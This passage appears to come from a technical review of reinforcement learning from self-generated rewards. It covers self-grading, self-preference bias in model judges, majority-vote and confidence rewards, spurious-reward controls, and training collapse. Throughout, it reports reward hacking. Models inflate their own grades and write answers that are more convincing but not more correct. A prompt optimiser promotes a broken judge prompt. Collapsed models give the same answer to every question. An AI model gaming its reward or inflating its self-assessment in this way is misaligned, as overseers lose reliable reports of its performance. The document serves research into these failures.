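Africa and Ting's models did not grade uniformly generously at the start, but their grades varied from sample to sample. Each update reinforced the grades that beat the running average, so the models learned to inflate them. GRPO would not have prevented this. If eight rollouts contain equally good answers and one happens to get a higher grade, that rollout gets a positive advantage, and so do the tokens of its grade. The result should therefore carry over to any scheme that trains the grade together with the answer. It does not carry over directly to the iterative self-judging of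 Yuan and colleagues, where DPO trained on the answers alone. The judge there can still drift, but no update rewards upward drift. The greater danger in that design is bias that differs from one answer to the next.

### More convincing answers

Bias in how a model grades its own answers can be enough to raise its grades without improving its accuracy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B accept or reject its own answers to GSM8K problems without seeing the correct ones, then trained it with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. On the full test set, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its actual accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

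Here, changes in the answers were enough to explain the rise without a more lenient grader. When Zhou froze the original judge and showed it only wrong answers, it accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after. The accepted errors were shorter on average after training, which rules out a simple preference for longer answers. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers written after training. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 76% to 92%. As a control, Zhou replaced the judge with an exact-match check and kept the rest of the training the same. The judge's grades were then no longer inflated, and accuracy rose by three points.

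Zhou chose a vulnerable setting, using an answer format that suppresses reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it must be small when a model is usually right. With step-by-step reasoning, the model began at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model began at 89% accuracy, the judge slightly underrated the answers.

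Other groups have had more success. *RLSR* (2025) reports that models can learn complex reasoning tasks from their own assessments, though reward hacking remains an open problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), rewards from a model's judgments worked about as well as labels on tasks with checkable answers, and using the live policy as the judge did no noticeable harm. Prolonged training still led to reward hacking. *StraTA* (2026) trains agents on simulated household and shopping tasks, using a reward for the actual outcome plus a small weight on self-judgment. The judge's agreement with GPT-5.5 about which steps were faulty rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. Since the outcome reward dominated, this is weak evidence about training on self-judgment alone.

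### Do models favour their own answers?

The best-documented uneven bias is **self-preference**, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' verdicts with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 94.5% of the time when people preferred its own answer, but 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

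More objective criteria do not remove the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models whether code would pass particular tests, a question a computer can check. GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall, but when code failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly passed it about 20 times as often if the code was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. The ratio was much smaller for most judges, and slightly below 1 for two.

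In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers with the models' names removed. Each judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. A judge can evidently score its own answers harshly and still favour them when ranking, and DPO learns from the ranking. Physicians had not finished their blinded review, so the study compares each judge only with other models.

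Some of what researchers have called self-preference is difficulty in judging. A model tends to be a poor judge of questions it cannot answer, and those are the questions on which preferring its own answer is a mistake. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with a baseline that replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference rate was 35.5%, only 0.3 points above the baseline, while Qwen2.5-72B's was 62.0%, 19.3 points above it. The remaining bias was generally larger in larger models.

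A judge's preference for its own writing would cancel in self-reward, because the policy wrote every answer in the group and they would all get the same bonus, like the extra point in the table. Wataoka and colleagues propose a different explanation for self-preference. They found that judges overrate text with low **perplexity**, meaning text the judge itself considers probable, whoever wrote it. This bias would not cancel, because a model's own answers differ in perplexity. Training on the judge's written verdicts would then favour the answers the model was already most likely to give, which is sharpening. Nobody in these studies measured that effect during training, so it remains an inference from how the judges behave.

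### Inflation without any training

Scores can also inflate when the model's weights don't change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues gave one model two roles, an author that revised college-application essays and a judge that graded each draft and suggested changes. After five rounds with GPT-3.5, the judge's scores were well above human annotators' scores, which had fallen in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and people rated its later drafts more highly.

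The gap between the model's scores and the human scores depended on what the model could see as author and as judge. GPT-3.5's scores stayed close to the human scores when it graded each essay without seeing the preceding conversation. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the grading criteria in the same way.

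A newer reasoning model shows a similar pattern on problems with known answers. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), Qwen3-8B checked and revised its own solutions to hard mathematics problems for up to 20 rounds. The model had not been trained as a checker, and the scores it gave kept rising while accuracy stagnated. On the hardest science questions, self-checking raised accuracy only from 1.5% to 2.1%.

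*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a cruder failure in a system that rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite deleted the whole rubric. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software substituted a 3 for every item, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system then promoted the broken prompt as its best version. Selecting the highest-scoring version can therefore exploit a faulty measurement even when no model has learned to do so.

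### Self-evaluation that is already present

Despite these failures, models can know something about the quality of their answers. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no training beyond pretraining, to predict how GPT-5.4 would score its answers from 0 to 9 on each of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers measured calibration as (1 − average error/9)², so perfect predictions score 1. With a few examples in context, the model reached 0.63 on a set of human-written prompts, an average error of roughly 1.8 points per score.

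They then trained it on 160 prompts, alternating two phases. The first used GRPO with the reward

reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × calibration

where quality is the outside judge's average for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second trained the model to write the judge's actual scores, with the loss applied only to the self-evaluation tokens so that it did not train the answer. Calibration rose to 0.73, an error of roughly 1.3 points, and the quality of the answers rose from 0.64 to 0.70. The gains persisted when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the scoring.

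As in Selfgrade, the model writes its own grade, and the grade affects its reward. But a model that always writes the top grade loses reward whenever the outside judge disagrees, so this setup doesn't meet the lemma's requirement that a perfect score always be available.

The evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Every judge is a language model, and each condition had a single training run. A model that always predicted the judge's usual scores would also beat random guessing, and the untrained model was better at predicting middling scores than extreme ones. Self-reward depends on a model's ability to rank its own answers to the same prompt correctly, and this kind of calibration does not establish that ability.

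## Early gains from agreement and confidence rewards, and what causes them

In 2025 several groups trained models on intrinsic rewards alone and reported gains in mathematics close to those from training with an answer key. Within months, other researchers got much of the same improvement from random rewards on some of the same models. The test scores did rise, but it is harder to determine how much of the rise the reward caused.

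### The reward formulas

Let p_t be the next-token distribution at position t of a rollout, y_t the token sampled there, T the rollout's length in tokens, G the number of rollouts in the group, and U the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The table follows He and colleagues' catalogue.

| Method | What earns reward | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Giving the group's most common final answer | 1 if the answer matches, otherwise 0 |
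| EMPO | Belonging to a large cluster of rollouts with the same meaning | cluster size / G |
| Intuitor | High self-certainty | average over t of KL(U ‖ p_t) |
| RENT, and one version of EM-RL | Low entropy at each position | −(average over t of the entropy of p_t) |
| A second version of EM-RL | Probable tokens, on average | (1/T) × Σ log p_t(y_t) |
| RLSC | A probable answer as a whole | Π p_t(y_t) |

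EMPO (entropy minimized policy optimization) works like a softer majority vote. In the earlier divisor example, five rollouts answered 10, two answered 9 and one answered 8, so EMPO would give these answers rewards of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The resulting GRPO advantages are +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68. Under majority voting, 9 and 8 both had an advantage of −1.29. EMPO penalizes the correct answer, 9, less than that because two rollouts reached it, but it still reinforces the wrong answer, 10.

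The last two formulas differ only in how they treat length. If every token has probability 0.9, the average log-probability is −0.105 whether the answer has 10 tokens or 100. The product of the token probabilities is 0.35 for the short answer and about 0.00003 for the long one, so RLSC rewards shorter answers.

### Two rewards on a four-token vocabulary

Entropy and self-certainty sound like two names for the same thing, but they can rank the same predictions differently. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the model's next-token distribution is A = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). With natural logarithms,

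entropy = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.94

self-certainty = −¼ × [ln(4 × 0.7) + 3 × ln(4 × 0.1)] = 0.43

The table adds a second distribution and the uniform one.

| Distribution | Entropy reward (minus the entropy) | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.94 | 0.43 |
| B: 0.4, 0.4, 0.19, 0.01 | −1.09 | 0.64 |
| Uniform: 0.25 each | −1.39 | 0 |

The entropy reward is higher for A, which has a clear first choice. Self-certainty is higher for B, where the model gives two tokens about the same probability but gives a fourth almost none. They differ because entropy weights each token by its probability, while self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally. In a real vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens or more, self-certainty therefore depends almost entirely on how little probability the model gives to tokens it would never write. Zhao, Kang and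 colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, chose self-certainty for Intuitor partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long outputs than entropy or perplexity.

Both methods bet that a model is usually more confident when it is correct.

### TTRL's results

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the questions from the same benchmark they tested it on, without the answers. The model generated 64 rollouts per question for the vote, and the GRPO update used 32 of them. The table gives pass@1 in percent before and after training. AIME and AMC are American school competitions, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems.

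| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (without its thinking mode) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

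Zuo and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME result as a 211% improvement, which amounts to about eight more problems solved out of 30. Training the same model on MATH-500 with the real answers gave nearly the same learning curve as training on its own votes. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others, so the model did more than settle on answers to the questions it trained on.

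Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse on the easiest MATH-500 problems than on those of middle difficulty, solving 25.9% compared with 36.3%. It also wrote its longest responses to the easiest problems, averaging 2,339 tokens under a limit of 3,072. After TTRL, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its responses to them averaged 624 tokens. The early failures on easy problems were probably due to rambling past the answer or failing to present one, rather than a lack of mathematical ability, so learning to stop would raise the model's score a good deal.

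### How a model can pass its own majority vote

One might expect the starting model's majority vote to be a ceiling, since the votes are the only thing TTRL teaches. It isn't. He and colleagues took 1,024 samples per problem from the untrained models and scored the most common answer. That gave 37.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 50.8% for the 7B model. After TTRL, a single sample was correct 48.9% and 68.1% of the time. (They label the problems AIME 2024, but the trained scores are the ones Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.)

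TTRL's early gains come partly from repeating the majority vote at every step. Older self-training methods take one vote from the starting model and train on those fixed labels, including the wrong ones. Under TTRL, an update on one question also changes the answers to others. The majority answer to a question can be wrong at the start and right fifty steps later, and from then on the reward for that question is correct.

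Zuo and colleagues add a second reason, which they call a "lucky hit". A wrong answer still correctly earns 0 if it differs from a wrong pseudo-label. On AIME 2024, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave scattered wrong answers, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. As a result, 92% of the individual rewards initially matched those that an answer key would have given, even though the model's vote picked the right answer for only 37% of problems.

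This second argument explains less than the 92% figure suggests. If three of 20 rollouts share a wrong answer, one is correct, and the other sixteen each give a different wrong answer, the vote assigns the correct reward to those sixteen, so 80% of the rewards are accurate. But the three rollouts that earn a point are all wrong, and each gets an advantage of +2.38, while the correct rollout gets −0.42, the same as the other sixteen. Training on that question therefore pushes the model toward a wrong answer, even though most of the rewards are accurate. However, when errors are scattered, fewer rollouts push toward the wrong answer, so questions with correct votes can more easily dominate training.

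### Intuitor's results

Zhao and colleagues trained on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with seven rollouts per problem and a small KL penalty. They compared self-certainty as a reward with GRPO using the real answers and GRPO using a vote among the samples. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-3B, in percent. LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting a program's output.

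| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Vote among samples | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Models trained with self-certainty as the reward came within about three points of models trained with the answer key in mathematics, and scored higher on code, even though none of the training problems involved code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding every token encourages the model to reason at more length before answering, and their trained models did begin to write explanations before their code.

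After ten updates, the self-certainty model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500, slightly above its final scores. The model trained on correct answers scored 75.8% and 59.6% at that point and kept improving. The confidence reward therefore produced its whole gain in mathematics within the first 1,280 problems, which suggests that the model was settling into a way of answering it already had.

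The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, almost certainly because it learned to respond to the prompt. It scored so low at first because it produced repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format, and it trained for too few steps to have learned grade-school arithmetic from its own confidence.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that papers on other confidence methods, which reward low entropy or self-consistency, reported large gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sometimes matching supervised training. They also note that the methods failed to carry over to Llama or OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

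### Random and wrong rewards

The obvious control is a reward with no information in it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran it, along with several others. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a public set of mathematics problems, changing only the reward:

- the answer key;
- a majority vote, taken once from 64 samples of the untrained model;
- a point for any response with something inside the box that marks a final answer, right or wrong;
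- a point for matching a label known to be wrong, chosen from questions where the model's majority was mistaken;
- a coin toss.

After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 29.1 points with rewards based on the answer key, 27.1 with majority vote, 24.1 with wrong labels, and 21.4 with random rewards. Random rewards raised accuracy whether they went to 70% of responses or 0.1%, though at different speeds. Rewarding no responses changed nothing, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

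The majority vote therefore contributed 5.7 of the 27.1 points, the difference between it and the coin toss. If anything, this overstates the vote's contribution, because the coin-toss run learned more slowly and had less time at its final level.

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and found strong gains for Qwen models but, with few exceptions, none for the others. Zuo and colleagues responded by testing more model families in a later version of their paper. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500, Mistral-Nemo from 40.8% to 51.0%, and DeepSeek-Math-7B from 42.3% to 52.4%. Shao and colleagues measured Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's starting score at 36.8% rather than 43.9%, so some of the conflict probably comes from prompts and settings. Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor worked on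 Llama-3.2 and OLMo-2, and that random rewards made training collapse in their setup. If that holds up, self-certainty contributed something in their setup that random rewards could not.

### Format and weak baselines

Training looks more effective than it is when the model's starting score is measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. They compared each paper's starting scores with the official ones and with standardised evaluations, and found that most of the papers' scores were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below a properly evaluated untrained one. Fixing the prompt, the sampling settings or the way the software extracted answers would therefore have given the same improvement without any training.

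For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, gives the starting score as 49.4% in the original and 64.3% on re-evaluation. Much of the effect disappears if one simply substitutes the second number:

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
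| Wrong answers | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Coin toss | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any boxed answer | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

The figures in the last column are rough, because a better evaluation might also raise the trained models' scores. Only testing the models before and after training under the same settings would settle this. Even so, rewarding a model for boxing its answer seems mainly to teach it to box answers.

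Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own replication. Wrapping the question in Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the scores of the base models, which had not learned that template. Much of the apparent gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from recovering the score it had without the template. They did not think this explained all the results, because wrong and random rewards still improved the Qwen base model but eventually harmed Llama.

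*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's reply, reports that the team's results hold across several prompts, which is a fair defence against the charge that they chose one unlucky prompt. It also reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points with no training. Training with random rewards raises it by 21.4 points, so the two may well be producing the same change in the model.

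TTRL's main result is less affected by this than most. Its starting score of 46.7% for the same model on MATH-500 is also low, but its final score of 83.4% is still 19 points above the re-evaluated baseline.

### Code that never runs

Shao and colleagues first explained their result by the model's tendency to write code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. It also wrote out the output itself, often correctly to many decimal places. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for answers in plain language. Every spurious reward raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions where the model switched from plain language to code.

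They then tested the habit directly by forcing each response to begin "Let's solve this using Python". This raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they withheld the reward from any response containing Python, rewarding boxed answers stopped helping. Rewarding wrong labels still helped as much as before on MATH-500, though less on harder tests. Writing code must therefore be one of several useful habits, and they noticed that repeating less was another.

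The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B shows the same process in reverse, with almost all of its gain coming from switching from code to plain language. It initially used code in 92.2% of answers, but its accuracy was 39.9% with code and 61.5% in plain language. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found cases that this account does not explain. On logic puzzles, random and format rewards had no significant effect on how often Qwen2.5-7B wrote code. Spurious rewards also helped Llama on two types of task, even though it almost never wrote code before or after training.

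Shao and colleagues offer two guesses about why wrong labels help. The first is that many wrong answers come from mostly sound reasoning, so rewarding them rewards some good steps. The second is that a response must reach a readable final answer to match even a wrong label.

### Questions seen in pretraining

Wu and colleagues propose that the model had memorized the test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, without being shown the rest. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

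These numbers are hard to explain unless MATH-500 was in the training data. That alone doesn't show that memorisation caused the gains, so Wu and colleagues built a test from randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which the model could not have memorised. On this test, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model. They conclude that this rules out general mathematical strength as the cause of the gains.

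That last inference goes further than the experiment supports. Long arithmetic strings leave little room for a better answering style, so random rewards might fail on them even if they work by bringing out useful habits. The results of Shao and colleagues on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, are closer to a fair test. Rewards based on the correct answers had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could partly complete from memory, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers had each added 10.2 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends the memory explanation by proposing that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

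*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training questions come from collections absent from Qwen's published list of sources, but Wu and colleagues were concerned about contamination of the test, not the training questions. A second reply, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026), offers more interesting evidence. It trained a version of OLMo-2 on coin-toss rewards with prompts made of random tokens, so there were no problems to solve. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

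Random rewards can thus produce large gains outside the Qwen family, even when training includes no real questions. Such gains can therefore occur without any information from the training questions, although the experiment does not show that the held-out problems were new to the models.

### Clipping in the optimiser

None of this explains how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. In GRPO, the advantages in each group sum to zero, so random rewards should discourage a good habit as much as they encourage it. This holds even if most rewarded answers are correct, because most penalised answers are then correct too.

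Shao and colleagues made clipping their main explanation in the revised version of February 2026. GRPO stops rewarding changes that take a token's probability more than a set fraction above or below its old value. If the fraction is 20%, a token with probability 0.9 has limits of 1.08 and 0.72. No probability can reach 1.08, so clipping only limits decreases for this token. Random updates therefore tend to make already likely tokens more likely, which strengthens whatever habit they belong to and raises accuracy if the habit is a good one.

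The supporting experiment removed clipping in three ways. Random rewards did not give a robust improvement over 650 steps in any of them, and the use of code no longer rose consistently. But runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed, and some improved anyway. *Exploration vs Exploitation* therefore treats clipping under random rewards mainly as a change in entropy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, cites work that finds the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal and attributes the gains to the model's strength. The review leaves the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

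My reading of the evidence would be out of place if it picked one winner, because the explanations are not rivals throughout.

Clipping could explain how noise strengthens a habit. That habit could be writing code, formatting answers tidily or recalling memorized answers, and which of these matters can vary with the model and the test.

### Twenty-five single problems

He and colleagues studied the same process one problem at a time. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems for 100 epochs, using the average log-probability as the reward. They tracked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable token.

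In 22 of the 25 cases, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong. In the other three it flipped, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The model became more confident in its answer in all 25 cases. The outcome depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two cases that improved, it mostly was, even though the greedy answer started out wrong. In the case that got worse, the rollout with the highest reward kept alternating between correct and incorrect.

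A net gain of one problem in 25 is much smaller than the jumps in the headline results, so most of those jumps must come from the effect that training on one problem has on others. He and colleagues tested this by training on six problems whose highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, again one at a time. Each time, two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. These were the same two that had become correct in the first experiment. They were already close to being solved, and other problems might not have changed.

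### Thirty-two wrong majorities

In the larger version, He and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem in a training collection and kept 32 problems on which more than 40% of the samples agreed on a wrong answer. They then trained the same model on these problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority of eight rollouts. Early in training, the majority answer was correct on one or two of the 32 problems. After 100 steps it was correct on none, and the model's rollouts increasingly agreed on the wrong answers. Its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

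This is close to the wrong-label experiment of Shao and colleagues, but with a newer Qwen model and far fewer problems. The labels cannot have taught the model any correct answers, so something else in the rewarded rollouts, such as finishing the solution and stating a result, must have carried over to the tests. According to He and colleagues, the training did no harm because the small training set moved the policy only slightly. On larger sets, the same reward later drives accuracy down. The experiment does not include a run on the same 32 problems with rewards assigned by coin toss, which would show whether the votes contributed anything.

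### Pass@1 and pass@k

The main gains are all in pass@1. Zuo and colleagues report that single-sample and majority-vote accuracy both rose, but they do not report pass@k. Zhao and colleagues decoded one greedy answer per question, which is not enough to measure pass@k.

TTRL's lead over the old majority vote doesn't show that the trained model can solve a broader range of problems, although He and colleagues infer that it does. Suppose an untrained model gives the correct answer to a problem 10% of the time and a particular wrong answer 15% of the time. Taking more samples won't fix its majority vote, yet the chance that 64 samples include at least one correct answer (pass@64) is already 99.9%. If training raises the probability of the correct answer to 60%, a single sample is more likely to be right than the old vote, but pass@64 hardly changes.

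Wu and colleagues come closest to a direct test, using the model's pass@16 before training as a plausible ceiling. On their random arithmetic problems, training with correct answers took Qwen2.5-Math-7B past that ceiling, but training with random rewards did not.

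## How training fails when agreement and confidence rewards are kept on

The gains from agreement and confidence rewards come early, some of them within ten updates. When training continued on the same rewards for hundreds of steps, accuracy usually fell, sometimes below its starting level, while the reward kept rising.

### Majority voting on 17,000 problems

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward, developed at about the same time as TTRL. At each step the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. They used the RLOO optimiser with a small KL penalty. RLOO resembles GRPO, but it compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the other answers to the same problem and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For comparison, they also trained the model on the same problems with a reward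 based on the real answers.

The training problems came from three sets: 17,398 competition problems from DAPO, 12,000 from MATH, and 919 from past AIME exams. The test problems came from AMC and two recent AIME exams, which were kept out of the training data. On the MATH and AIME sets, training with voting matched the best scores from training with real answers. On DAPO, it kept pace at first and peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, reaching about 75% of the final accuracy of the run with real answers. Its accuracy then fell sharply, while the run with real answers kept improving.

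As accuracy fell, the self-reward and the KL divergence from the base model suddenly jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered 1 to every problem. Asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. Before training, it had started a sensible derivation. When all 32 rollouts answer 1, they all earn full reward, whatever the question.

At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps. The decline therefore began roughly halfway through the first pass, so overfitting to repeated problems cannot have caused it. The run on past AIME problems made ten passes in only about 570 steps, so it ended at about the point where the DAPO run peaked. The MATH run also collapsed once training went beyond two passes, or about 1,500 steps. The good results on the two smaller sets may therefore be partly due to when training stopped,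 although the size and difficulty of a training set also matter. A small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop.

### Correct reasoning, wrong answer

A collapsed model may still be able to solve the problems it answers wrongly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward and shows two rollouts from step 846, both of which earned full reward. In one, the model correctly calculates that it needs 68.4 grams of sucrose to prepare a solution, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derives the correct formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answers 0.

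In the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained, the reasoning disappeared as well. A majority-vote reward allows both outcomes because it depends only on the final answer and doesn't directly constrain the text before it. Falling entropy is therefore an unreliable warning sign. Shafayat and colleagues describe the text before the answer as essentially random, with very high entropy, even though the answers no longer varied.

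*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp drops in three other models trained on MATH with the same reward: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. However, the paper uses majority voting as a baseline to compare with its own method, and better settings might have kept that baseline stable for longer.

### Tuning delays the collapse

He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards: majority voting, self-certainty, low average entropy, average log-probability, and the probability of the whole answer. Each step used 64 problems with eight rollouts each. Early on, majority voting matched or beat training with the real answers. They then varied four settings one at a time, with these results for majority voting:

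| Setting | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature (higher means more random answers) | 0.6 to 1.2 | Low values were unstable; 1.2 stayed stable for longer but had a lower peak |
| Rollouts per problem | 4 to 32 | 32 collapsed within 180 steps and 16 within 220; 8 or fewer lasted a full pass |
| Mini-batch size | 1 to 64 | 1 collapsed within 20 steps; 64 was the most stable |
| KL penalty | None or 0.005 | The penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps |

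Adding rollouts may not help. A larger vote identifies the model's current most common answer more consistently, and He and colleagues think this makes training reinforce that answer faster.

The mini-batch size is the number of problems used for each weight update. With a mini-batch of 64, the model makes one update per step before sampling new answers, while with a mini-batch of 1 it makes 64 updates on the same answers. He and colleagues attribute the collapse to rewards that go out of date during those 64 updates. The number of updates may also matter, because 20 such steps already contain 1,280 updates.

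When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They conclude that tuning affects when these rewards fail but not whether they do. This is well supported for majority voting but less so for self-certainty, which stayed level at every number of rollouts in their tuning runs and did not collapse when they added a KL penalty. It also brought little improvement, and one pass is only about 270 steps, so it might have declined later.

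He and colleagues also say that the timing of the collapse depends on the model's initial knowledge rather than on engineering choices. Their table of results is hard to reconcile with this claim, since the same model can last 20 steps or 1,000 depending on the settings.

### Why the rewards fail differently

The five rewards led to different kinds of bad output:

| Reward | What it measures | How it failed |
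|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | Product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Low entropy | Average over tokens | Repetition |
| Average log-probability | Average over tokens | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | Average over tokens | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | Final answer only | Slow decline |

The first three failures follow from the formulas. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, so its entropy reward is −0.5. The model then repeats a phrase for another 300 tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so each of those tokens might have a probability of 0.995 and an entropy of about 0.03. The average entropy over all 400 tokens falls to about 0.15, and the reward rises to about −0.15, although the original answer hasn't changed.

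If the reward is instead the probability of the whole answer, shorter answers tend to score higher, so the same 300 tokens of repetition would cut the reward to about 22% of its original value.

He and colleagues suggest that correcting for length, for example by using the average log-probability, would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But average log-probability is also one of the five rewards they tested, and it led to repetition, so this correction seems to replace short answers with repetitive ones.

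Majority voting gives no direct advantage to short or repetitive text, which may be why performance declined more slowly under it. The slow decline under self-certainty is harder to explain. He et al. say that comparing each prediction with a uniform distribution sharpens the policy less aggressively than raising probabilities directly. However, self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so predictable filler should raise it. It also did much worse when other researchers used it to train a model to write code.

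### Shrinking answers to programming problems

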